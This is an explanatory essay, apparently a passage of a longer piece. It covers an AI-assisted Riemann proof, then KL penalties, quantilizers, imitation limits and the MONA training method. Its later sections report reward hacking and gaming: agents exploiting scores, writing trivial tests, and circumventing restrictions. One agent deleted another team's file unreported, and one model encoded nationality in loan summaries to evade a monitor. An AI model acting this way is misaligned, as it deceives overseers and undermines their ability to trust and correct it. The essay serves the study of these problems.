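He had chosen the problem and guided Claude to the right setting, so Claude didn't make the discovery alone. He says Claude far outpaced him near the end. His account is early, and he admits that he hasn't yet mastered much of the mathematics. Others are now trying to explain the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

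Many people had expected a proof to need a new theory. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls Tao saying in March 2026 that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. In October Tao said that AI still couldn't make progress on the problem, and suggested that people and AI together might do so around 2050. So far, mathematicians have found no new kind of mathematics in the proof.

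Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on existing mathematics. He divided mathematics into 35 fields, assigned each part of five Lean proofs to a field, and counted how often a step in one field used a step from another. The Riemann proof spanned 12 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed fields. Both figures were the highest among the five proofs, which included Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids.

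These figures are only suggestive. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software produced the whole analysis, sorting code into fields by file and result names. A formal proof must also include any background theory that Mathlib lacks, so some of the 12 fields may reflect gaps in the library rather than ideas in the argument.

### Novelty of concept and novelty of scale

A proof can have novelty of concept, meaning it contains an idea that people didn't have, or novelty of scale, meaning it combines familiar ideas in a way too long or too broad for any person to have put together. The early evidence suggests that the Riemann proof is mostly new in scale.

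Breadth matters when a problem needs techniques from several fields. Suppose it needs five particular techniques, and a mathematician knows a tenth of all techniques. The chance that they know all five is about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A team of specialists might know all five between them, but each would have to recognise when a technique from their own field was relevant to the others' fields. A model trained on the literature of every field has a better chance of making the connection.

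Every proof is a path through a vast tree of possible arguments, so Zador compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's. But the tree is much too large to search the way Deep Blue searched chess positions, so Claude must have had a good sense of which paths were promising. In that respect it was more like AlphaGo, whose first network suggested a few moves worth examining.

The two kinds of novelty can be hard to tell apart. Theta lifts and Stepanov's method are both decades old, but deciding to use √X lifts in a row may itself count as a new idea. The same difficulty arose with AlphaZero's chess concepts, which might have been new ideas or old ones with different weights. A shorter proof would help, and Alpöge expects the argument to shrink a great deal, and quickly. If someone reduces it to a few hundred pages of standard techniques, the original length will look like a result of how he and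 Claude found the proof. If the short version depends on a principle that nobody knew, the original proof contained a new concept that its length had hidden.

Yates calls the proof mathematics' "Move 37 moment", after AlphaGo's move. Both shocked experts to a similar degree, but Go players had a rule against move 37, whereas no mathematician had thought of this argument. Mathematicians could tell within a day that the proof was valid, but they will need to learn a good deal before they can see why it works. It is closest to the third kind of unconsidered option, the kind that requires teaching, except that people could use the checker to accept the result before the teaching began.

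### Does a proof have to explain?

Buzzard says nobody yet knows why the theorem is true. For many mathematicians this is a serious loss, because they already believed the hypothesis and wanted a proof mainly to learn why it was true.

Silvia De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must be intelligible and that mathematicians must be able to share its ideas. For most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the main ideas that make it true. They also value proofs because a reader can, in principle, check one without taking anyone's word for it. On this view, someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because Lean has checked the proof is relying on testimony.

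The part about independence is less convincing than the part about ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that mathematicians often trust results from outside their own field. In principle, a person working alone could read Alpöge's code, though it would take about 24 years at ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year. At the end, the reader might be sure that every line was correct and still be unable to state the main idea, which an intelligible proof would supply and this one doesn't yet.

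Whether to call the code a "proof" is partly a question about words, since the theorem is true either way and people can build on it. If people understand a proof, they can also adapt its method to other problems, notice where the method will fail, and teach it. Hales, by contrast, says that what matters to him is that mathematics is consistent and reliable enough to support science. Someone who cares most about this has good reason to welcome a checked proof even before anyone can explain it.

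The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) goes further than De Toffoli and Duede. It appeared a few hours before the Lean organisations announced their result, and argued that no mathematician could be fully certain the proof was correct and that nobody could reasonably take responsibility for it. The checks have dealt with the doubt about correctness and partly answer the concern about responsibility, since named organisations now vouch for the theorem's statement and its proof. But nobody yet has an explanation for them to vouch for. The association also worries that a few companies control the systems producing such results, and that concern doesn't depend on whether the proof is valid.

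The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a $1 million prize for the problem. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". The principles behind the institute's rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and the institute expects reaching that understanding to be arduous. Tao has asked for more work on digesting proofs, which means finding the main ideas in a long argument and presenting them so that others can use them. This may become the slowest part of mathematics, as AI systems produce proofs faster than people can study them.

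### The Fourier transform and authors on video

Four days after the Riemann announcement, OpenAI settled an old question about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. For a signal of n measurements, the obvious method takes about n² operations. The fast Fourier transform, which became widely known in 1965, takes about n log n. In *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), Andreas Maier reports OpenAI's proof that about n√(log n) operations are enough in the standard linear-circuit model, and that no method in that model can do better. For about a million measurements, n log n is 21 million operations and n√(log n) is 4.7 million. Both figures ignore constant factors, which could make the new method slower in practice.

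People could test the first half of this result by running the method and counting its operations. The second half covers every possible circuit, so only a proof can establish it. OpenAI's proof comes with a version that Lean has checked.

Experts hadn't been looking very hard for such results. *The Mathocalypse* (Scott Aaronson, 2026) describes methods OpenAI had published in October for the Fourier transform and for multiplying whole numbers, which take slightly fewer than n log n steps. In a note on the multiplication method that month, the mathematician David Harvey wrote that n log n was widely believed to be the best possible. People who believed this had little reason to spend years searching for a faster method.

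STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027. Its programme committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, so each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI, but each can submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The public list for 2027 shows 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

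Alpöge could probably not have made a good video of this kind on 20 November, because he released the proof before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The rule would have delayed the paper until he or a co-author could explain it. When a result has already been checked, readers wait some time longer for it but gain a person to learn from.

A video is still a weak test of understanding, since an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote. It would be harder to fake answers to questions the author hasn't seen, like the grandmasters' new puzzles. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a similar proposal from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

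### Decisions without a formal statement

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to check because experts had agreed on exactly what the hypothesis meant long before anyone proved it. Claims about which decision is best rarely have such an exact, agreed meaning. For example, "Starting vasopressin now gives this patient the best chance of survival" can't be written in Lean without first replacing the patient with a mathematical model.

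The AI Clinician's developers had such a model, the simulated intensive care unit built from hospital records. They could have used Lean to verify that their system chose the best treatment in each of the model's 750 states. The proof might have been flawless without showing doctors whether the model had left out how ill a patient looked at the bedside.

Formal verification is more useful when people build the thing they want to reason about. Engineers can write down what a program or a circuit must do, and then prove that a design does it. They still have to choose the right requirement, and a circuit like Thompson's may depend on effects that their description leaves out. A company deciding whether to enter a new market has no such requirement, because people disagree about what would count as success and can't list everything that might affect it. An AI system can give reasons for its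 advice, but a proof checker can't check them without a formal statement of what to prove.

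## Penalising an AI system for departing from human behaviour

People can rarely state a practical decision precisely enough for a proof checker, so developers often use a cruder safeguard. They let a system search for high-scoring actions but penalise it for departing from what trusted people would do. The advice to keep sepsis policies close to doctors' usual choices is based on the same idea.

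### Measuring the departure

The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares the system's policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

KL = Σₐ π(a) × ln [ π(a) / π_ref(a) ].

The fraction is the system's probability of taking action a divided by the reference's. The formula averages the logarithm of this fraction over the actions the system takes. The result is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is zero if the policies are identical and infinite if the system ever takes an action to which the reference assigns zero probability.

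When developers train a language model with RL, the reference is normally the model as it was before that training. They subtract β × KL from the reward, where β is a number they choose. A computer can calculate this penalty for every token without anyone reading the text. The earlier model learned largely from human writing, so staying close to it is a rough way of staying close to people. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent work, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, sometimes omits the penalty.

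*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, gives a formula for the policy that does best under such a penalty. It makes each action's probability proportional to

π_ref(a) × exp(score / β).

We can apply this to the earlier example, in which people choose option A 70% of the time, B 29.9% and C 0.1%, and the options' scores are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.80.

| β | Share of choices that go to C | Average result if C is worth 0.80 | Average result if C is worth 0.10 |
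|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.9% | 0.512 | 0.499 |
| 0.05 | 26% | 0.584 | 0.402 |
| 0.02 | 99.95% | 0.80 | 0.10 |

A perfect imitator gets about 0.506. A strong penalty keeps the system near that figure whether C is good or bad, and a weak one lets it behave like a maximiser. Developers have to choose β without knowing what C is worth.

The penalty prevents some reward hacking. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared training with and without it. With an ordinary learned reward, which tends to overrate unfamiliar answers, the penalised model did much better. After the researchers made the reward pessimistic about such answers, the model did better without the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies similar pessimism when a system writes many answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. This pessimism still lowers the scores of good unfamiliar answers.

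### One drastic step can be cheap

If the reference gives an action a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the system always takes it, the penalty is ln(10,000), or about 9.2 nats. The penalty applies once, so it averages less than 0.01 nats per token over a reply of 1,000 tokens.

A system might also make 1,000 choices between two equally good words, picking one of them 60% of the time where the reference picks each half the time. Each choice adds about 0.02 nats to the penalty, which comes to 20 nats in total. This harmless preference for certain words is therefore penalised more than twice as much as one drastic action, so a limit high enough to allow the preference would easily allow the drastic action too.

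The penalty is even smaller if the system takes the drastic action only some of the time. A system that takes it one time in ten incurs a penalty of about 0.6 nats, although it is 1,000 times as likely as the reference to take the action. The KL divergence measures how improbable the system's behaviour is under the reference, so it does not distinguish a catastrophic action from a trivial one that is equally improbable.

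Other measures can be worse than the KL divergence. In a 2025 paper on reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between two policies in the probability of any event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would let a system move 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even one that people would never take. The KL divergence would impose an infinite penalty for this, provided the reference policy gave that action exactly zero probability.

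### Choosing among the best human-like actions

Jessica Taylor proposed a limit on every action instead of on an average. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, described her design, the quantilizer, in its announcement *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions people might take by expected score, keeps the top fraction q, measured by how often people choose each action, and picks one of those at random in proportion to how often people choose it.

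Let D(a) be the probability that a person takes action a. Within the top fraction, these probabilities add up to q, so the quantilizer has to divide each by q to make them add up to 1. An action on the boundary gets less than this, and actions below it get nothing. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was for people. Adding up all the actions that could lead to some outcome gives

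probability under the quantilizer ≤ p / q,

where p is the outcome's probability when people act.

If people would cause a particular disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes it at most once in 100,000, and one with q = 0.01 at most once in 10,000. By the same reasoning, the expected harm that the score leaves out is at most 10 or 100 times what it would be if people made the decisions.

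In the example with A, B and C, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses C 1% of the time and B the other 99%. It averages 0.523 if C is good and 0.516 if C is bad. Both are better than the imitator's average, mostly because the quantilizer never chooses A.

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes no action more than ten times as likely as it is under human behaviour, so its KL divergence from human behaviour is at most ln(10), or about 2.3 nats. In this example it is about 1.2 nats. An optimiser limited only to a total KL divergence of 2.3 nats could take an action with a 1-in-10,000 probability under human behaviour about 32% of the time, while the quantilizer could take it at most 0.1% of the time.

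### Where the quantilizer's limit fails

The limit does not protect against harm that people already often cause. If 5% of salespeople's pitches mislead the customer and these pitches sell best, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 may mislead every customer, because the p/q limit is 0.05 / 0.05 = 1.

Small risks also add up over many decisions. If people cause some accident once in a million decisions, they have about a 10% chance of causing at least one in 100,000 decisions. At ten times the rate, the chance is about 63%. The increase can be far greater when a harm requires several unusual actions in a row. Suppose it takes five actions, and people take each one 1% of the time, independently of the others. People would do all five once in 10 billion attempts, but a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chose each action separately might do so once in 100,000. Applying the limit to whole plans avoids this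 multiplication, but requires a good model of which plans people would choose.

MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend heavily on the choice of human distribution. It also argues that a quantilizer would avoid building a maximiser to do its work if people rarely did so. This argument is less reassuring than it was in 2015, because many people now delegate tasks to AI agents.

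Carey (2019) adds, in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, that quantilizers have the best guarantee when the score may omit large harms but not large benefits. Suppose a laboratory's staff occasionally follow up an odd result and discover a valuable drug, but the score counts only routine tests. The best-scoring tenth of their behaviour may include none of this follow-up work. If the omitted harms and benefits could both be unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

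Carey also tested quantilizers in three games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score measured how far a simulated hopping robot leaned forward, and a system trained to maximise it leaned until it fell over. In all three games, quantilizers achieved more of what Carey wanted than the maximisers did. They clearly beat pure imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than it in the other two games, so much of the protection seems to have come from copying people.

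The method may also be too weak to attract developers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online discussion, argues that selecting the best of a language model's outputs in this way improves results less efficiently than training a bigger model. A reply points out that quantilizers are meant to be safer than maximisers, not safer than the model they sample from.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

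These limits work best when the reference accurately predicts what people would do. In practice the reference is a model of people, and its errors can let the system do things people would never do. Suppose the demonstrators would never press a certain button, but the imitator gives them a 1-in-1,000 chance of pressing it. A system that presses it one time in 1,000 has zero divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite.

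Cohen and colleagues show that even an ideal imitator would have this problem in unfamiliar situations. Their imitator's forecast is a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that might describe the demonstrators. Each program's weight starts at 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler programs count for more, and falls if the program predicts the demonstrations badly.

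For any program H that predicts the demonstrators well, there is another program that behaves exactly like H until some event E happens, and from then on takes whatever actions earn the most reward. If E has never happened, both programs have made identical predictions, so past data cannot favour H. The second program is Δ bits longer because it has to describe E, the reward, how good a plan to look for and how to search for one. Its weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the weight of H.

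The same construction works for every program, so after E happens, at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is on maximising reward. A system that maximises reward from then on incurs a total penalty of at most ln(2^Δ), or about 0.69Δ nats. If Δ were 30, the fraction 2^−Δ would be about one in a billion, and the total penalty would be at most 21 nats.

Their Theorem 1 states that after any unprecedented event, some policy gets as close as you like to the highest possible reward, while its divergence from the imitator stays within a limit set by the length of those descriptions. The limit doesn't depend on how well the demonstrators behaved or how long the system goes on acting. The system could copy people until the event, which adds no divergence, then use its whole allowance to switch. After the switch, the imitator's predictions take the new behaviour into account and give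 it a higher probability, so continuing adds little divergence.

More training data helps only by using up simple events, and there are always more of them. "The system's millionth decision" is unprecedented until it happens. After that, "the system's billionth decision" is still to come, and its description is barely longer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it is eventually smaller than even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

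The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous and the system is clever enough to achieve it. No one can build the ideal imitator, but the researchers think a problem that affects such careful reasoning should worry anyone who builds an approximation.

The result is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation alone is probably safe. An imitator that only samples from its own forecast would switch to maximising reward about once in a billion such situations if the forecast gave that switch a weight of 2^−30, whereas an optimiser would search for the switch because it scores well. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* also warns that a model which imitates human decisions well may have to learn the planning behind them. That would be dangerous if the planner had aims of its own, but a planner that reproduced people's aims and mistakes would still be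 an imitation.

### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open language model, to generate conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained a system to choose the teacher's words and rewarded it when another program classified the student's replies as cheerful. Unmodified Mixtral generated the student's replies and was also the reference for the teacher.

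The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Either the system found a high-scoring strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was too strong for it to learn at all. They then set a strict limit of 10 or 20 nats on how far the system could depart from human behaviour in each 256-token conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, which the program scored as neutral, worth half a point. Because empty turns are short, the teacher could fit in many and collect half a point for each. It switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because once the conversation contained several silences, Mixtral gave further silence a higher probability. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy but couldn't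 sustain it completely.

With a budget of 10 nats, a system can always do something that the reference gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the system stayed closer to Mixtral than to the people Mixtral had learned from.

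When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred unmodified Mixtral's teaching to the 10-nat system's 85% of the time, and to the 20-nat system's 89% of the time. Doubling the length of the conversations while keeping the same budgets halved the average divergence per token, but the 10-nat teacher was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat teacher more often. A low average is therefore not evidence that a system is behaving normally.

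The experiment was small, and the researchers discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had learned much less than the others. The experiment does show that a system can exploit an imitator's uncertainty within a fairly small budget, but it tested only part of the theory. Although silence was a simple strategy, the experiment did not show that high-scoring strategies are usually simple.

Some imitators are overconfident. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated robots that were penalised for departing from a neural network's predictions of what an expert would do. Away from the expert demonstrations, the network's predictions were poor but almost certain, so the penalty grew very large and pulled the robots towards them. The robots learned much better with a reference that became less certain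 in unfamiliar situations. But that uncertainty also gives a capable optimiser room to act harmfully, so using such a reference to improve learning may reduce safety.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference, based on the imitator in the 2021 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

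Suppose one plausible model of a driver gives a 70% chance of braking and a 30% chance of swerving, while another gives 50% for each. The imitator brakes 50% of the time, swerves 30% of the time and asks the driver what to do the remaining 20% of the time. If a third plausible model gives no chance of swerving, the imitator won't swerve unless the driver chooses to.

As long as the true description of the demonstrator is in the set, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. The KL formula divides by this probability, so a system's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, and any system within the limit for the imitator is also within it for the demonstrator. The ordinary rule is roughly to avoid what you know the demonstrator would never do, and Cohen and colleagues extend it to anything the demonstrator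 might never do.

The 2021 paper tests the imitator in a toy travel agency, where it recommends restaurants to three clients who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models of the agent it was copying. Over 20 runs, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 time steps, and no client left. On average, clients need a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

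Requests for help become rarer because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. For example, the probability could be 1/√t at decision t, which is 1% at the 10,000th decision and 0.1% at the millionth. The total number of requests could still grow without limit, so someone has to remain available to help.

Nobody can yet run this imitator at the scale of a language model, because it would have to weigh an enormous number of possible descriptions of people. Developers could instead train several models and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be an improvement, but they hesitate to recommend it where a mistake could be catastrophic. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and the guarantee fails if none of them describes what people would do.

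It is also unclear how a person would help. They can tell a restaurant adviser what to recommend, but may not know what to do in a situation that nobody has met before. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' proposal wondered what the imitator's questions would even be in such cases.

### Good options that become too expensive

A tight limit also excludes good options that people have dismissed. AlphaGo's model of human players gave Move 37 a probability of 1 in 10,000. Playing it would count as a departure of 9.2 nats from human play, the same as an equally rare blunder. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would play it at most one time in 1,000, however well it scored.

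The penalty is even larger for plans that are unusual throughout. If a good plan has 20 steps and people would take each with probability 1 in 10, its penalty is 46 nats. A plan that looks entirely human apart from one disastrous 1-in-10,000 step has a penalty of only 9.2 nats. A limit of 20 nats would rule out the good plan and allow the disastrous one.

In the same LessWrong discussion, a commenter objected that the safeguard works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another thought people could judge a wider range of results than of behaviour, and so might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would take. That is true when the result is easy to recognise and the steps do no harm, but the safeguard exists because the score can be flawed.

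Cohen and colleagues accept some loss of performance. They hope for a system that is "decently-superhuman" without being catastrophic, and say they have no plan for reaching the best possible performance. The evidence that even this is achievable is informal. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), an earlier paper by Cohen and Hutter, describes a cautious reinforcement learner that asks a mentor for help. They prove that it eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor, but the only example they give of it doing better is a toy case.

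The penalty for an option can fall as people learn. If professionals started playing a move like move 37 in one suitable position out of 20, the penalty under an imitator trained on their new games would be about 3 nats instead of 9.2. But a player not bound by the limit would first have to try the move, as AlphaGo did in Seoul.

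## Reward hacking, and rewarding only plans an overseer can foresee

Penalties for departing from human behaviour can rule out good options just because people rarely choose them. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a training method, MONA, to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. It depends on whether an overseer can see why each step is useful, instead of on whether the step resembles human behaviour.

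High-scoring behaviour counts as reward hacking only if the designers would reject it once they understood it. Move 37 doesn't count, because AlphaGo's designers were baffled by it at first but later delighted.

### High scores that nobody wanted

Dharna and colleagues collected accounts of reward hacking from the researchers who encountered it. Mikayel Samvelyan's team trained agents to fight battles in the computer game StarCraft II by rewarding them for damaging enemy units. Some units have shields that slowly regrow. The agents learned to leave these units alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again, collecting the reward each time.

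Another team trained an agent to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the 1987 dungeon game NetHack. The agent succeeded in 40% of its games, a higher rate than any earlier agent had achieved. The researchers then found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mould and ate it, which causes hallucinations in which every monster's appearance keeps changing. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the scoring program recorded a success.

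In a third case, Martin Riedmiller's team used reinforcement learning to control the plasma in a real fusion reactor in Switzerland. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which amazed the physicists there, but it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose and put the machine under heavy mechanical strain. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy and asked the team never to use it again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it still controlled the plasma.

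People already knew about everything these systems exploited. StarCraft players know that shields regrow, NetHack's rules include hallucination, and the reactor's engineers knew to leave those coils alone. The designers hadn't ruled these actions out. A plasma physicist could have listed the forbidden coils in advance, but people seldom mention what all their colleagues take for granted.

Experts avoided both the coils and move 37, and both scored well. The Go players' rule turned out to be too broad, but the engineers' rule was meant to keep the reactor from breaking.

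### Cheating by AI agents in 2026

Language-model agents that work with real software have many more ways to reach a goal improperly. In October 2026, Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described unintended actions that the company's model Claude had taken on real websites. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

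The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

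Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, so models from the same company can differ widely. Over 1,000 tasks like these, the best model would cheat about 8 times and the worst about 628 times. However, Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so everyday rates may be quite different. It can also count only the cheating its researchers know how to recognise.

Cheating makes it harder to find out what a model can do, because a model that passes a hard test by exploiting a flaw in it may seem to have an ability it lacks, as the NetHack agent did. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. Learning to cheat may also lead to other misbehaviour. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August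 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously in other ways.

### Patching needs someone to notice

Developers usually patch reward hacking: they notice the bad behaviour, then change the reward or the environment so that it no longer earns reward. Dharna and colleagues describe two teams of simulated agents playing hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, so the researchers enclosed the playing area. Later the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which the designers hadn't meant to allow either.

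Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that patching works only if someone can recognise that the behaviour is bad, find a fix that doesn't ruin the system, and replace the system before it does serious harm. All of this was easy in hide-and-seek, where anyone watching could see an agent gliding around on a box.

Training a system against a detector can make matters worse. Suppose developers train an agent to earn money, it finds an illegal way to do so, and a scanner catches it. If they penalise the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, it can avoid the penalty by giving up the scheme or by disguising it, and disguising it earns more money. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

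This is less of a problem when developers use a detector only to stop actions and alert people. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a testing environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and notifies a person, but only if it recognises the behaviour.

### Brilliant, or a fault in the score?

Farquhar and colleagues expect AI systems to find strategies that no expert can follow, as AlphaGo did. They argue that a high-scoring strategy nobody understands may be either a good one that people never discovered or a bad one that led to unfamiliar situations where the score was wrong. They don't think we can count on overseers to tell which it is, or even to notice that they need to ask.

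The second explanation couldn't apply in Go, because the rules define exactly who has won. It did apply to the NetHack agent's 40% success rate, and the researchers discovered this only because they could watch the games and recognise a yellow mould. If the agent had used a trick they couldn't follow, they might have published the result as a breakthrough.

Researchers working on scalable oversight try to solve this problem by helping people judge more of what AI systems do, for example by having other AI systems point out flaws. Farquhar and colleagues worry that this may not extend human judgement far enough. They propose training the system so that it has no incentive to learn long plans that the overseer can't follow. The overseer only has to withhold approval from steps that have no visible purpose, and doesn't need to recognise a bad plan.

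Reward hacking can take one step or several. A single-step hack is one undesired action that scores well, such as telling a user what they want to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that score well only in combination. For example, a pupil who writes an exam on Monday and sits it on Friday can guarantee full marks by setting absurdly easy questions, even though setting them earns nothing on Monday.

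### A forecast in place of the future

MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action aᵢ, in situation sᵢ, that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁ᵀ γ^(j−i) × r(sⱼ, aⱼ) ].

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the average total of all later rewards up to the final step T, where γ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. The pupil's easy questions increase the second term.

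MONA removes that term and has the system maximise

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The optimisation is therefore short-sighted, but the system can still learn to carry out long plans, because the overseer approves of steps that prepare for later ones. In the exam example, the teacher would grade Monday's questions by how well they seemed likely to test the subject, and Friday's marks would not affect how the pupil learned to write questions.

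Developers can do this with an existing learning algorithm. They can record the system's attempts at a task as usual, split each attempt into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and train on the steps as if they were separate tasks.

In one of the experiments, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Suppose a reviewer gives careful tests and trivial tests the same score, 0.9, and this score counts a tenth as much as the share of tests the program passes. Suppose also that the agent's program would pass 70% of the careful tests and all the trivial ones.

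| | Careful tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for writing the tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Later reward for the program | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| What ordinary RL compares when choosing tests | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| What MONA compares when choosing tests | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary RL rewards the trivial tests more than the careful ones. Under MONA, both kinds get the same reward, so the agent will probably keep writing whichever kind it wrote before. If the reviewer also valued tests that covered many cases, MONA would reward the careful ones more.

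Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a causal diagram. A system has an incentive to influence something only if doing so can affect a reward credited to its current action. Under ordinary RL, every later situation and reward meets this condition. Under MONA, only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval do, so a system gains nothing by setting up a hack for later, even if it could work out how.

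The proof is about incentives and doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A model may have learned bad habits elsewhere, such as from its training text, and MONA wouldn't correct them if the overseer didn't object. The system still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval, for instance by making an action sound more useful than it is.

### Tests written to be easy

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary RL in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards and approval.

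In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model checked that each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered different cases. The researchers used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They told the model that it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve it.

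Under ordinary RL, the model at first became better at programming. After about 500 training steps, it began to repeat one trivial test ten times and write a program that did just enough to pass. On a list-sorting problem, its test used a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model used Python's built-in sorting command. Programs also lost 0.002 points per character, so the ordinary RL model gained another 0.016 points by leaving out that command.

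The model trained with ordinary RL scored higher on the reward the researchers had specified, but the MONA model did better on carefully prepared tests that neither model had seen. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method. Models trained with MONA sometimes tried the hack but didn't learn to rely on it.

### Loan decisions that depended on nationality

In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers invented the applications so that the "correct" answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and their finances only 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 −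 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision.

The model trained with ordinary RL scored well above 0.4, while its penalty from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other, and to base its decision on the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its decisions changed. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

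A reader of one of these summaries would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The researchers detected the trick by comparing pairs of applications, and they knew to vary the nationality because they had designed the experiment around it.

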